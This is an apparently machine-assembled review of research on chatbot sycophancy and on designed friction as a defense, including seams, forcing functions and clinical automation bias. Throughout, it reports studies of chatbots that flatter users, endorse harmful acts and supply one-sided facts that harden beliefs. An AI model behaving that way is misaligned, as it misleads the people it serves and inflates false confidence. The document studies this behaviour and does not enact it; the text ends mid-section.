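# Designed friction in chatbot interfaces as a defense against sycophantic reinforcement

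## How an agreeable chatbot strengthens what its user already believes

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user when the facts or the user's interests do not warrant it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to write plausible replies, and their replies tend to favor whatever the user seems to think. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) observes that a chatbot will probably agree with a user who asks whether films are getting longer, and also with one who asks whether they are getting shorter. A user who asks only one of these questions can become more confident without becoming better informed. Sycophantic reinforcement is the strengthening of a user's existing belief by a chatbot whose answers depend on that belief.

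One proposed defense is designed friction, which means adding constraints or interruptions to an interface, such as a warning label or a forced pause, to make the user think, check or stop. Few experiments have tested it on a sycophantic chatbot. Most of the evidence comes from AI systems whose mistakes were unrelated to the user's opinions, and whether that evidence applies to sycophantic chatbots depends on how sycophancy harms users.

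*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy broadly enough to cover uncritical support for a user's factual claims, judgments and feelings. It separates sycophancy from hallucination, the production of statements with no basis in reality or in the available data. A hallucinated court case is wrong whoever asks for it, but a sycophantic answer can do harm even if it consists entirely of true statements that happen to suit the person asking.

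Training is part of the cause. Developers refine a language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, a second model learns to predict those marks, and further training pushes the chatbot toward answers with high predicted approval. The marks don't show whether a rater preferred an answer because it was correct or because it was pleasant. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), in its review of earlier work, traces sycophancy at least partly to such preference data. Developers can make a chatbot too agreeable even by their own standards. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that had made the chatbot conspicuously flattering.

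The tendency has persisted. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading chat products of September 2026. In each message, the user described a decision and said which way they were leaning. Every model, on average, gave more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. The slant has not grown measurably since 2024.

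### Over-reliance, automation bias and reinforcement

Research on people working with AI has mostly studied a different problem, whether they follow bad advice. Over-reliance is following AI advice when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that over-reliance is a behavior, not a feeling. A programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole has over-relied, however little they trust the tool. Under-reliance is rejecting correct AI advice that would have helped. Appropriate reliance is following the AI when it is right and one's own judgment when the AI is wrong.

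| | User follows the AI | User keeps a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance, if the user's own answer is right |

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself, and it is one cause of over-reliance. A doctor who stops examining a scan once software has marked it as clear shows automation bias. If the software missed a tumor, the doctor has also relied on it too much.

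Sycophantic reinforcement fits badly into the table, because the table compares the user's answer with the chatbot's. When a chatbot repeats the user's own mistake, the two answers are the same, and the user acts the same way whether they follow the advice or ignore it. An experimenter who counts how often people switch to a wrong recommendation would find no switches. The chatbot's agreement instead changes how certain the user is, and perhaps whether they keep looking or listen to anybody else. In practice the categories overlap. Ibrahim and colleagues list sycophancy among the causes of over-reliance, because people more readily accept an output as accurate when it matches what they already believe. Somebody with only a faint hunch may well act on it because the chatbot agreed.

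### Errors that follow the user's opinion

Ordinary AI errors are independent of what the user thinks, while sycophantic errors follow it. A hypothetical example shows why this difference matters. A user answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and an adviser, whose errors are independent of the user's, is right 80% of the time. They agree on 62% of questions, and when they agree the user is right about 90% of the time, so the user can reasonably become more confident. When they disagree, the user is right only 37% of the time, so the disagreement is a useful warning.

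If the adviser always echoes the user, the user is still right 70% of the time, but a user who thinks the adviser is independent will feel 90% sure. If the adviser echoes the user on half the questions and answers independently on the rest, its agreement justifies about 78% confidence. Its disagreements are as informative as those of a fully independent adviser, but they occur half as often, on 19% of questions instead of 38%.

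An agreeable chatbot poses a problem for any safeguard that works by making people compare its answer with their own. The comparison can expose a mismatch when the chatbot's errors are independent of the user's, but when the chatbot repeats what the user already believes, even a careful user will find that the answers match.

Batista and Griffiths give the argument a general form. Their imaginary user is an ideal reasoner who revises beliefs by Bayes' rule, so that the new probability of a hypothesis *h* is proportional to its old probability times *p(d | h)*, the chance of seeing the evidence *d* if *h* were true. If the evidence comes from the real process, the reasoner closes in on the truth, or on the nearest available approximation to it. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws its evidence from *p(d | h\*)*, where *h\** is the hypothesis that the user has just voiced. Averaged over all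 the hypotheses that users might voice, belief after one exchange then equals belief before it:

E[*p(h | d₀, d₁)*] = *p(h | d₀)*

Here *d₀* is what the user knew at the start and *d₁* is what the chatbot contributes. Users as a population learn nothing, but each user keeps seeing examples that fit *h\** and grows steadily surer of it. The derivation assumes only that users mistake the chatbot's examples for a fair sample, and it does not require wishful thinking.

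Batista and Griffiths ran an experiment based on a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason in 1960. They showed 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the hidden rule over three rounds, while a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supplied further sequences. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Most people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two", and sequences that fit that guess also fit the rule, so they seem to confirm it. When the chatbot produced random even-number sequences regardless of the guess, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 8.4% when it was instructed to confirm the guess and 5.9% when it had no special instructions. The uninstructed chatbot also inflated participants' confidence about as much as the deliberately sycophantic ones.

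A chatbot instructed to contradict the user's guess did only modestly better than the confirming one, at 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. A sequence chosen to oppose the user's idea still depends on that idea, and in this puzzle sequences chosen independently of it helped far more. However, a three-round number game in which nobody has anything at stake is weak evidence for a general rule.

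### Quarrels and political opinions

The best-known evidence on real opinions concerns people's view of their own conduct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or proposed to do. Their test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, all of them cases in which the community had ruled against the poster. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. For statements describing harmful acts such as forgery or deception, the rate of endorsement was 47%. (The article's headline figure, that AI affirms users "49% more often than humans", looks like an average of gaps in percentage points, since the human baseline for the Reddit posts was zero and no ratio to zero exists.)

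Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects of such endorsement. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from the forum and read a single reply that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the difference the affirming version made, on seven-point scales.

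| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 (about 62%) | −1.34 (about 28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 (about 43%) | −1.04 (about 21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 (about 25%) | −0.49 (about 10%) |

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had already reported the tone experiment and the live chat in a preprint with 1,604 participants. The 2026 article in *Science* added the experiment on labels, which matters here because a label is about the simplest form of friction. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it and their opinion of its quality, but had no detectable effect on its influence on their judgment. A cooler, more mechanical tone did not weaken that influence either.

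The effect appeared in people's writing as well as in their survey answers. In an exploratory analysis of letters to the other party in the dispute, 75% of participants who received the disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received the affirming one. Participants nevertheless rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more, and were 13% more willing to use it again.

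The experiments had no neutral condition, so they cannot show which of the two chatbots influenced people. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants tended to read attempts at a neutral reply as quiet approval. That is a fair reason for leaving the condition out, but some unknown part of each difference may come from the disapproving chatbot weakening people's conviction that they were right. The remembered quarrels also had no outside verdict on who was in the wrong, unlike the imagined disputes, in which a crowd had judged that the person was.

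*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political views, with 3,285 participants in all. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which had instructions to validate their view, instructions to challenge it, or no instructions. A control group talked with it about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Participants rated their position and their certainty before and after the conversation.

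*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a validating chatbot made users' attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and more certain by 4.04 points, while a challenging chatbot reduced extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. These changes are small, but they followed one brief conversation on subjects where people rarely change their minds. The chatbot without instructions did not significantly increase extremity, which Rathje and colleagues had not expected.

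Their third experiment separated the effects of validation and facts by comparing chatbots that supplied facts with chatbots that only agreed or disagreed. When the chatbots supplied facts, the sycophantic version left people more extreme than the disagreeable one did. Without facts, there was no difference. Validation explained how much people enjoyed the conversation, and one-sided facts explained the change in attitude. Together with the failure of a cooler tone in the work of Cheng and colleagues, this suggests that removing the compliments would leave most of the reinforcement in place. An interface would also have trouble showing that the facts are one-sided, because each one can be accurate and the fault lies in those left out.

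### When talking to AI pulled people away from their first leaning

Conlon and Schwardmann tested how chatbots affect people's actual choices. They gave each of 1,510 Americans ten of 30 decision problems from economics and neighboring fields, such as dividing savings between a safe account and a fund, sharing money with a stranger, estimating a tax bill, or saying whether they would support a policy that raises both incomes and prices. For each problem, participants first said which way they were leaning. The study then randomly assigned them to decide immediately or to chat first, for up to four minutes, with either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

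Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, whereas reinforcing their first impressions should have moved them further apart. Without a chat, the two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The chatbot lowered the choices of those leaning up by 0.113 and raised the choices of those leaning down by 0.103, so the gap shrank by 0.216, or about a fifth. The gap narrowed on 25 of the 30 problems, though the effect reached even marginal significance on only ten. On problems with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers who had not seen these results, and 82.3% predicted that the groups would move apart.

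All this happened even though the chatbot was sycophantic by any of their measures. About 62% of the considerations it raised favored the user's leaning. In the version with added sycophancy, 77% did, and the remaining convergence (−0.033) was statistically indistinguishable from zero. So sycophancy did push people back toward their starting point, but in the ordinary chatbot the other 38% of considerations, plus some plain facts, outweighed that push. The balance of arguments predicted the outcome better than agreement did, and flattery predicted it least well, which fits Rathje and colleagues' finding on one-sided facts.

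Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect flattery and discount it. In the earlier example, a person who knows that the adviser echoes half the time settles at 78% confidence and is not misled. Some of their data fit this account. People who use AI at least weekly converged more than others, which would be expected if experience teaches discounting, though frequent users may differ in other ways too. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, also found people on Reddit who test ChatGPT with deliberately bad ideas or put the same question to another model. But the other experiments are hard to reconcile with this account. Participants in the political study regarded the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased. Those in the quarrel studies often called an affirming chatbot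 "objective" or "fair", and in the labeling experiment the adviser most swayed the people who saw it as more objective. People may be able to discount a chatbot's agreement about a tax estimate but not about their own behavior.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the studies compared. All three found that a more sycophantic chatbot leaves people closer to their starting view than a less sycophantic one does. They differ on whether an ordinary chatbot is worse than none. The experiments of Cheng and colleagues could not test this, since everyone in them received a reply. The political study did include people who had not discussed the topic, and compared with them, the uninstructed chatbot did no significant harm. The evidence so far suggests that the typical chatbot does not radicalize its average user on an average question, though it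 gives less correction than it could.

The same difference in what was compared probably explains why users seem to like sycophancy in one study and not in another. Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with disapproval. Conlon and Schwardmann compared extra affirmation with a chatbot that was already agreeable, and participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and enjoyable. Similarly, in an experiment with 224 people, Sun and Wang (2025) found that sycophancy from an already friendly chatbot made it seem less authentic and lowered trust. People appear to like agreement up to roughly the level that current products provide. Removing that agreement has a drawback, however. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective chatbot lower on respect than an ordinary one or either of two sycophantic ones.

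In that study, participants' confidence in their opinions rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the increase did not differ significantly between the objective and the sycophantic chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that people became more confident after an ordinary chat, including on questions of taste where nobody could say whether they had improved. Some of the certainty people gain from a chatbot may come from talking the matter through with anything, and without a suitable control group, researchers would attribute it to sycophancy.

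The kind of belief also matters. In a fishing game, a participant's leaning about how valuable a catch to hold out for is perhaps a minute old when the chatbot begins to influence it, and the participant has no reason to defend it. A view on abortion, or on who was to blame for a falling-out, is older and more closely tied to the person's identity. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm in such areas. They found no sign of this in their own moral problems, but those were about sharing money with strangers and paying for carbon offsets. The conversations in all three studies were also short, whereas people in a belief spiral, in which user and chatbot reinforce each other until the user is highly confident of something false, have sometimes talked to the chatbot for days.

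## What counts as designed friction

Proposals for protecting users from an agreeable chatbot draw on two traditions in interface design. Seamful design shows users a system's limits. Design friction makes a system slightly harder to use, so that people act less hastily. A single feature can do both, and writers often conflate the two, but they help users in different ways.

### Seamful design

A seam is a limit or join in a system that the interface shows to the user instead of hiding. The idea goes back to a conference talk by Mark Weiser, *Building Invisible Interfaces* (1994). Weiser, a computer scientist at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, imagined each person surrounded by many small computers that demand as little attention as a good pencil. Yet he listed "seamless" among his field's misleading concepts and set "beautiful seams" as a goal. He argued that it is easy to make everything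 the same and hard to let each thing be itself alongside the others. As a practical example, he noted that wireless bandwidth varies as people move about, so a designer has to decide how much of that variation to hide from them.

Chalmers and MacColl, in *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing*, developed these remarks into a design approach. A mobile phone displays its signal strength, so a user with a weak signal can move somewhere else. It normally hides the handover from one transmitter to the next, because most people have no use for that information.

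Their best example is a chase game in Sheffield, in which three runners on the streets hunted online players across a shared map. Satellite positioning misplaced the runners by an estimated 12.4 meters on average, and by more in narrow streets. On the first day, the runners struggled to catch many players. By the second, they had learned where the positioning worked well and where it failed, and they did better by waiting for players to wander into the areas where it worked.

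Chalmers and MacColl also describe a museum system in which they displayed a visitor's position as an exact point, although the sensors could be off by nearly two meters. They concluded that a blurred area might have served people better. A designer with uncertain information can show only what is known to be correct, show everything as if it were correct, show the uncertainty, or exploit it. A chatbot that states guesses and established facts in the same confident prose shows everything as if it were correct.

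*Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) brought seams into explainable AI, the study of ways to show why an AI system produced its output. The paper uses "seam" to mean a mismatch between what designers assumed and the conditions in which people use the system, whether or not anyone reveals it. In its main example, a bank's software rejects a good customer's loan application and lists factors that look sound to the loan officer. The real cause is an outdated rule. Developers last updated the software in 2020, when applicants could have up to three active loans. Regulatory changes in 2021 raised the limit to five, and this customer has four. An officer who knew about the mismatch could order a manual review. Revealing the seam shows what the software could not have taken into account, in addition to the ordinary explanation of why it decided as it did.

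Ehsan and colleagues want a revealed seam to help the user do at least one of three things: act on the AI's recommendation in an informed way, justify rejecting it, or adapt the output to a use the designers had not planned. Phone users put a seam to unplanned use when they blame a bad signal for ending a call, sometimes while the signal is strong, as Chalmers, MacColl and Bell note in *Seamful Design*. If a seam helps with none of the three, the designer can leave it hidden. Some seams will stay hidden anyway because no system reveals everything, a point *PatchLens* (2026) takes from earlier work on seamful design.

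The evidence for this approach is thin. Ehsan and colleagues tried it with 43 AI practitioners and users, who worked through the loan case and then discussed their own products. Participants could find seams and argue for showing them, but nobody measured whether loan officers who see seams make better decisions.

Sycophancy fits the definition well because people tend to mistake a chatbot's agreement for an independent judgment. An interface could correct this by telling users when the chatbot gives a different answer without knowing their opinion. Users could give the agreement less weight or rephrase the question. A general notice that AI makes mistakes also reveals a seam, but it gives users much less to act on.

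### Friction and microboundaries

Cox, Gould and Cecchinato (2016), in *Design Frictions for Mindful Interactions*, define design frictions as points of difficulty that people meet while using a technology. Designers usually try to remove them, but Cox and colleagues argue for adding some microboundaries, which are small obstacles placed before an action to give the person a moment to reflect. They compare a microboundary to freezing a credit card in a block of ice. The owner can still use the card, but has to wait for the ice to melt and may reconsider the purchase.

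Some people build microboundaries for themselves. Office workers in an earlier interview study had installed a separate app for work email so that they would not end up answering it on a Saturday night. The underlying theory is that people have a fast, automatic mode of thought and a slower, deliberate one, and that a small obstacle can move them from the first to the second.

Designed friction doesn't have to reveal anything to the user. Cox and colleagues cite experiments in which people copied numbers more accurately when the numbers appeared in a less legible font. The font added no information about the numbers or the computer, and it apparently worked by making people read more carefully. A blank 30-second wait before a chatbot's answer is the same kind of device. A confidence bar, by contrast, reveals a limit of the system but adds no friction, because a hurried user can ignore it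 without losing any time.

A delay can even mislead users. In many chatbots, the reply appears a few words at a time, and Bhat and Long (2025) argue in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth* that this typing effect makes the chatbot seem to be thinking. They suggest a line telling users that the response was ready at once and the slow display is for show. That line would turn a bare delay into a seam, but it would often be false, because language models generate text piece by piece.

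Designers can combine friction with seamful design. *Sensible AI* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which software prompts a doctor looking at a predicted diagnosis to view similar cases that ended in different diagnoses. The prompt interrupts the doctor and shows that the prediction could be wrong. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) also recommends seamful design as a response to AI decisions that arrive with "zero friction".

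A pause before a chatbot's answer gives users time but no new evidence. If a sycophantic answer repeats a user's mistake, waiting 30 seconds for it doesn't correct the mistake. The pause can help only if the user uses it to recall something that counts against their view or to check other sources.

### Three mechanisms

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, offer the most useful classification so far. They collected 24 recent papers on human-computer interaction and found 73 designs that deliberately interrupt or constrain the user, many of them meant to curb phone or social media use. They then grouped the designs by what changes for the user. Most work in one of three ways:

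- **Eliciting a contribution** requires the user to supply information, reasoning, judgment or action that the ordinary interface would not ask for. One design makes programming students explain AI-generated code before they can use it.
- **Restricting access** delays or withholds something that would otherwise be available at once. One decision aid hides the AI's suggestion for 30 seconds.
- **Reshaping the output** changes the amount, form, organization or role of what the system presents. One tool colors the passages of an answer that may be wrong.

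Four designs use two mechanisms. About a dozen entries went into a leftover group. Many of these are closer to seams than to friction because they mainly display information, such as a timer showing how long someone has been scrolling or a note on a model's limitations. The boundary is loose, however, since the colored passages also display information, and Chen and Gero describe their collection as exploratory.

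The table sorts the main devices proposed against over-reliance and sycophancy. It follows Chen and Gero's treatment of similar designs, except for the independent answer, which is generated without access to the user's stated opinion. Their collection has no close equivalent, so the independent answer's place in the table is inferred.

| Device | Mechanism | What it asks of the user | What it reveals |
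|---|---|---|---|
| Answering before seeing the AI's answer | Eliciting a contribution; restricting access | To commit to a view | Any difference between the two answers |
| Forced wait | Restricting access | Time | Nothing, unless the interface gives a reason |
| Break reminder | Restricting access | To choose whether to continue | Perhaps how long the session has lasted |
| Panel of alternative answers | Reshaping the output | To compare | That the AI could have answered differently |
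| Independent answer | Reshaping the output | To compare | Whether the agreement holds up when the AI does not know the user's view |
| Confidence display | Reshaping the output | Only to look | An estimate of how likely the answer is to be wrong |
| Warning label | Leftover group | Only to read | A general limit of the system |
| Chatbot or prompt that disagrees | Reshaping the output | To consider an objection | A case against the user's view |

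Having users answer a question before they see the chatbot's answer is the classic example of a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick judgment and requires or invites analytical thought before a decision. With a sycophantic chatbot, this could backfire if the interface passes the user's answer to the chatbot, which can then agree with it. A panel of alternative answers has a similar weakness, because all of them may lean toward the user's opinion if the question includes it.

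### Hard cases

Designed friction must be meant to make the user think, check or stop. A strict reading of this definition excludes most warning labels and any confidence bar the user can ignore. They still belong in the comparison because designers propose them for the same purpose and can turn either into friction by making the user respond to it.

A delay caused by a slow server is not designed friction, because nobody intended it. It may still have the same effect as a deliberate pause, since a 30-second wait gives the user the same time to reconsider in either case. A message saying that the server is busy reveals a seam, a part of the system that users don't normally see, but it doesn't make the delay designed friction.

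Usage caps are harder to classify. A company deliberately restricts access when it limits free users to a fixed number of messages, and the cap does make people stop. But it normally exists to limit costs or sell subscriptions, and it applies whether the user is checking a recipe or sinking into a delusion. It might end a harmful conversation, but only by chance. A cap would count as designed friction if the company introduced it to break up very long sessions, or if users set it for themselves, like the office workers with their second email app.

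A literal reading of the definition would count a cancellation button buried under six screens as designed friction, because the company has added a constraint on purpose to make customers stop. But the company wants them to give up, whether or not they have thought about it. Designers call such tactics dark patterns. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) defines these as deceptive or manipulative design choices that may undermine users' autonomy or well-being, and lists 37 that could apply to chatbots, including barriers to deleting an account.

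Cox and colleagues argue that dark patterns keep people in a fast, automatic mode of thought, while microboundaries move them out of it. That distinction fits a pre-ticked box, but not a confusing cancellation process, which is a dark pattern that demands slow, deliberate effort. A better test is whose purpose the effort serves. One screen warning that deletion will permanently erase every conversation serves the user, but five more screens of special offers serve the company.

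Joshi and colleagues count sycophancy as a dark pattern. They apply the term to harmful designs whether or not anyone intended the harm, because a chatbot can learn manipulative behavior in training. By that standard, a pause that harms users is also a dark pattern, even if its designers meant well. Joshi and colleagues recommend both natural breaks in conversation and simple exits, so users would meet more friction when continuing and less when leaving.

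A chatbot instructed to disagree counts as designed friction if its purpose is to make the user think. Chen and Gero's collection includes one that answers every idea with harsh criticism. Such chatbots can still be ineffective, as the contradicting chatbot in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle was.

### Helpful friction and obstruction

Brett Frischmann, a law professor at Villanova University, argues in the interview *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps* that friction must serve a purpose, such as giving people time to consider consequences or notice alternatives. He points out that towns put speed bumps on some residential streets, but nobody wants one every five yards.

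Chen and Gero call friction productive when it directs users' effort toward the task, their own reasoning or the chatbot's answer. While choosing designs to test, they tried random capital letters, shaking text and symbols in place of some nouns, but dropped them all because readers had to put their effort into deciphering the reply. They also rejected long waits as out of proportion to a quick exchange of messages. Even a sensible rule such as a minimum prompt length can also misdirect effort, as when one participant in their experiment met it by adding strings of repeated letters.

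Chen and Gero add that the same constraint can help one person and obstruct another. The chatbot's questions are useful to someone still forming a view, but they frustrated one participant who had already chosen a position and wanted material to support it. Chen and Gero therefore suggest letting users switch friction on when they want it. That seems right for writing a short essay, but it is a problem as a defense against sycophancy. An agreeable chatbot is most likely to mislead a person who has made up their mind and wants backing, and that person is probably the last to switch the friction on.

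A fair standard for judging friction is whether it gives users a better chance of finding out that they are wrong, takes time and effort in proportion to the stakes, and lets them continue if they still want to. Users' annoyance can't settle whether friction is obstructive, and neither can a company's assurance that it is good for them, since a company that makes subscriptions hard to cancel could say the same. A 20-second pause before a chatbot endorses someone's plan to stop taking their medication could meet this standard if the pause came with a reason and something to check. The same pause before a pasta recipe would be obstructive because so little is at stake.

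## Cognitive forcing in clinical and other decision support

Medicine has long experience of making people stop and reason before they decide. In 2003, emergency physician Pat Croskerry published a paper on what he called cognitive forcing strategies. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, a doctor using such a strategy monitors how they are making a decision and deliberately reasons through cases where intuition may fail. Some strategies are general, and others target one known error. For example, a doctor who finds a fracture on an X-ray might make a rule of looking for a second one.

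A strategy for checking a diagnosis works only if the doctor remembers to use it. A cognitive forcing function builds the check into the procedure, for example as a checklist or a diagnostic time-out. A diagnostic time-out is a planned pause in which the doctor reviews a diagnosis before acting on it.

Such checks exist because an early diagnosis is hard to abandon. In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, a simulator trial that did not involve AI, 20 of the 21 physicians in the control group (95%) diagnosed the case correctly, compared with 15 of the 23 who began with a wrong diagnosis (65%). Six of the other eight kept their initial diagnosis.

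### Checklists and training in medicine

Studies of cognitive forcing in medicine have had mixed results, and most tested training or checklists, not the time-out alone. According to the emergency medicine review, mental health professionals taught about cognitive errors made fewer mistakes on written cases of bipolar disorder in children. But training in forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' errors on computer-based cases. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, cite studies in which checks at the moment of decision worked better than teaching doctors about bias beforehand.

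*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports a randomized trial that found no benefit from SLOW, a checklist that prompts doctors to ask whether they are sure, what is lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. Doctors and medical students solved ten short cases online, each written to trigger a particular bias. Those who had to complete the checklist after each case got 2.8 right on average, compared with 3.1 in the control group. The confidence interval is consistent with a gain of at most about half a case out of ten.

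The trial's small final sample is a serious weakness. About 300 people started, but most dropped out or gave unusable answers, leaving 76 for the analysis. The checklist also did not slow people down by a statistically significant amount, and O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether participants just clicked through it.

In separate interviews, 20 doctors and students thought aloud while solving the cases, most of them with the checklist. Participants generally liked the checklist. Many reconsidered how they had framed the problem, and some made safer plans even when their first diagnosis did not improve. O'Sullivan and Schofield point out that thinking aloud may itself make people reason more slowly, which could explain why the checklist looked better in the interviews than in the trial.

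One reason for the mixed record may be that many diagnostic errors don't come from haste. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do. A checklist can't supply knowledge the doctor lacks. Time may also matter less than expected. In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, how a case was framed affected whether emergency physicians identified a particular diagnosis, but time pressure did not. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* describes three experiments in which interrupting physicians partway through a case had no detectable effect on their accuracy. The first used word puzzles as the interruption, which gave the physicians a break from the case but no prompt to reconsider it.

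Reflection may still help with hard cases, according to earlier research summarized in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*. But most of the evidence comes from written cases and simulators, and *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* finds the same limitation across studies of how clinicians think.

### Clinicians misled by wrong AI advice

AI advice can act like the wrong starting diagnosis in the simulator trial. In the best-known demonstration, which Sánchez describes in detail, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image had a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

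| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI's rating was right | Correct when the AI's rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare good advice with bad advice, so part of each gap comes from correct ratings helping the radiologists. The AI was also wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment shows that even very experienced radiologists can be misled, but it can't show how often this happens in a clinic.

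Sánchez reports a smaller study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases both with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The absence of a prompt misled the readers, who had no wrong recommendation to question.

Experience protected readers more fully in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulging arteries) in brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI. With so few readers, the difference may reflect the individuals as much as their experience.

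Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan. Its 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each then diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered recommendations. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

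NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that consulting the chatbot was optional and that about 70% of participants did so. The course did not make them immune, but because everyone had taken it, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The trial also had no group working without AI.

The source of the advice may matter less than its content. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that labeling a reply as AI-generated did not weaken its influence.

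In all these studies, the AI's errors did not depend on what the clinician already believed. The closest clinical parallel to sycophantic reinforcement appears in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, in which radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When residents changed a rating, they gave various reasons, such as the AI pointing out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. The article suggests that this may be passive reassurance.

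Clinicians can also underuse AI. Sánchez describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, though the trial did not test this. If so, friction that only made them more suspicious of AI could have led them to dismiss more correct suggestions.

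### Forcing functions in a meal-planning task

Buçinca and colleagues applied cognitive forcing, an idea from medicine, to AI advice in an online experiment. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavor. They picked the ingredient to remove from one list of about ten and its replacement from another list of similar length. Someone guessing at random would pick the right ingredient to remove about 10% of the time and get both choices right about 1% of the time.

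The AI was a simulation that correctly identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it failed to recognize that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the second most, which was always a low-carbohydrate food. A participant who looked carefully at the plate could therefore catch the mistake.

One group of participants had no AI. The other five versions of the interface all offered the same kind of suggestion, with an explanation that listed how much each replacement would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste:

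- **Explanation:** the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately.
- **Uncertainty:** as above, but the interface also displayed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure.
- **On demand:** participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- **Update:** participants made their own decision first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** a message that the AI was processing the image appeared for 30 seconds before the suggestion.

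The first two were baselines, and the last three were the forcing functions. Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 people in the United States. They excluded 49 who had mostly tried to remove ingredients that weren't on the plate, and 12 who saw only designs left out of the paper. Each of the remaining 199 answered two blocks of 12 scored questions, using a different version of the interface in each. The AI was wrong on three questions per block.

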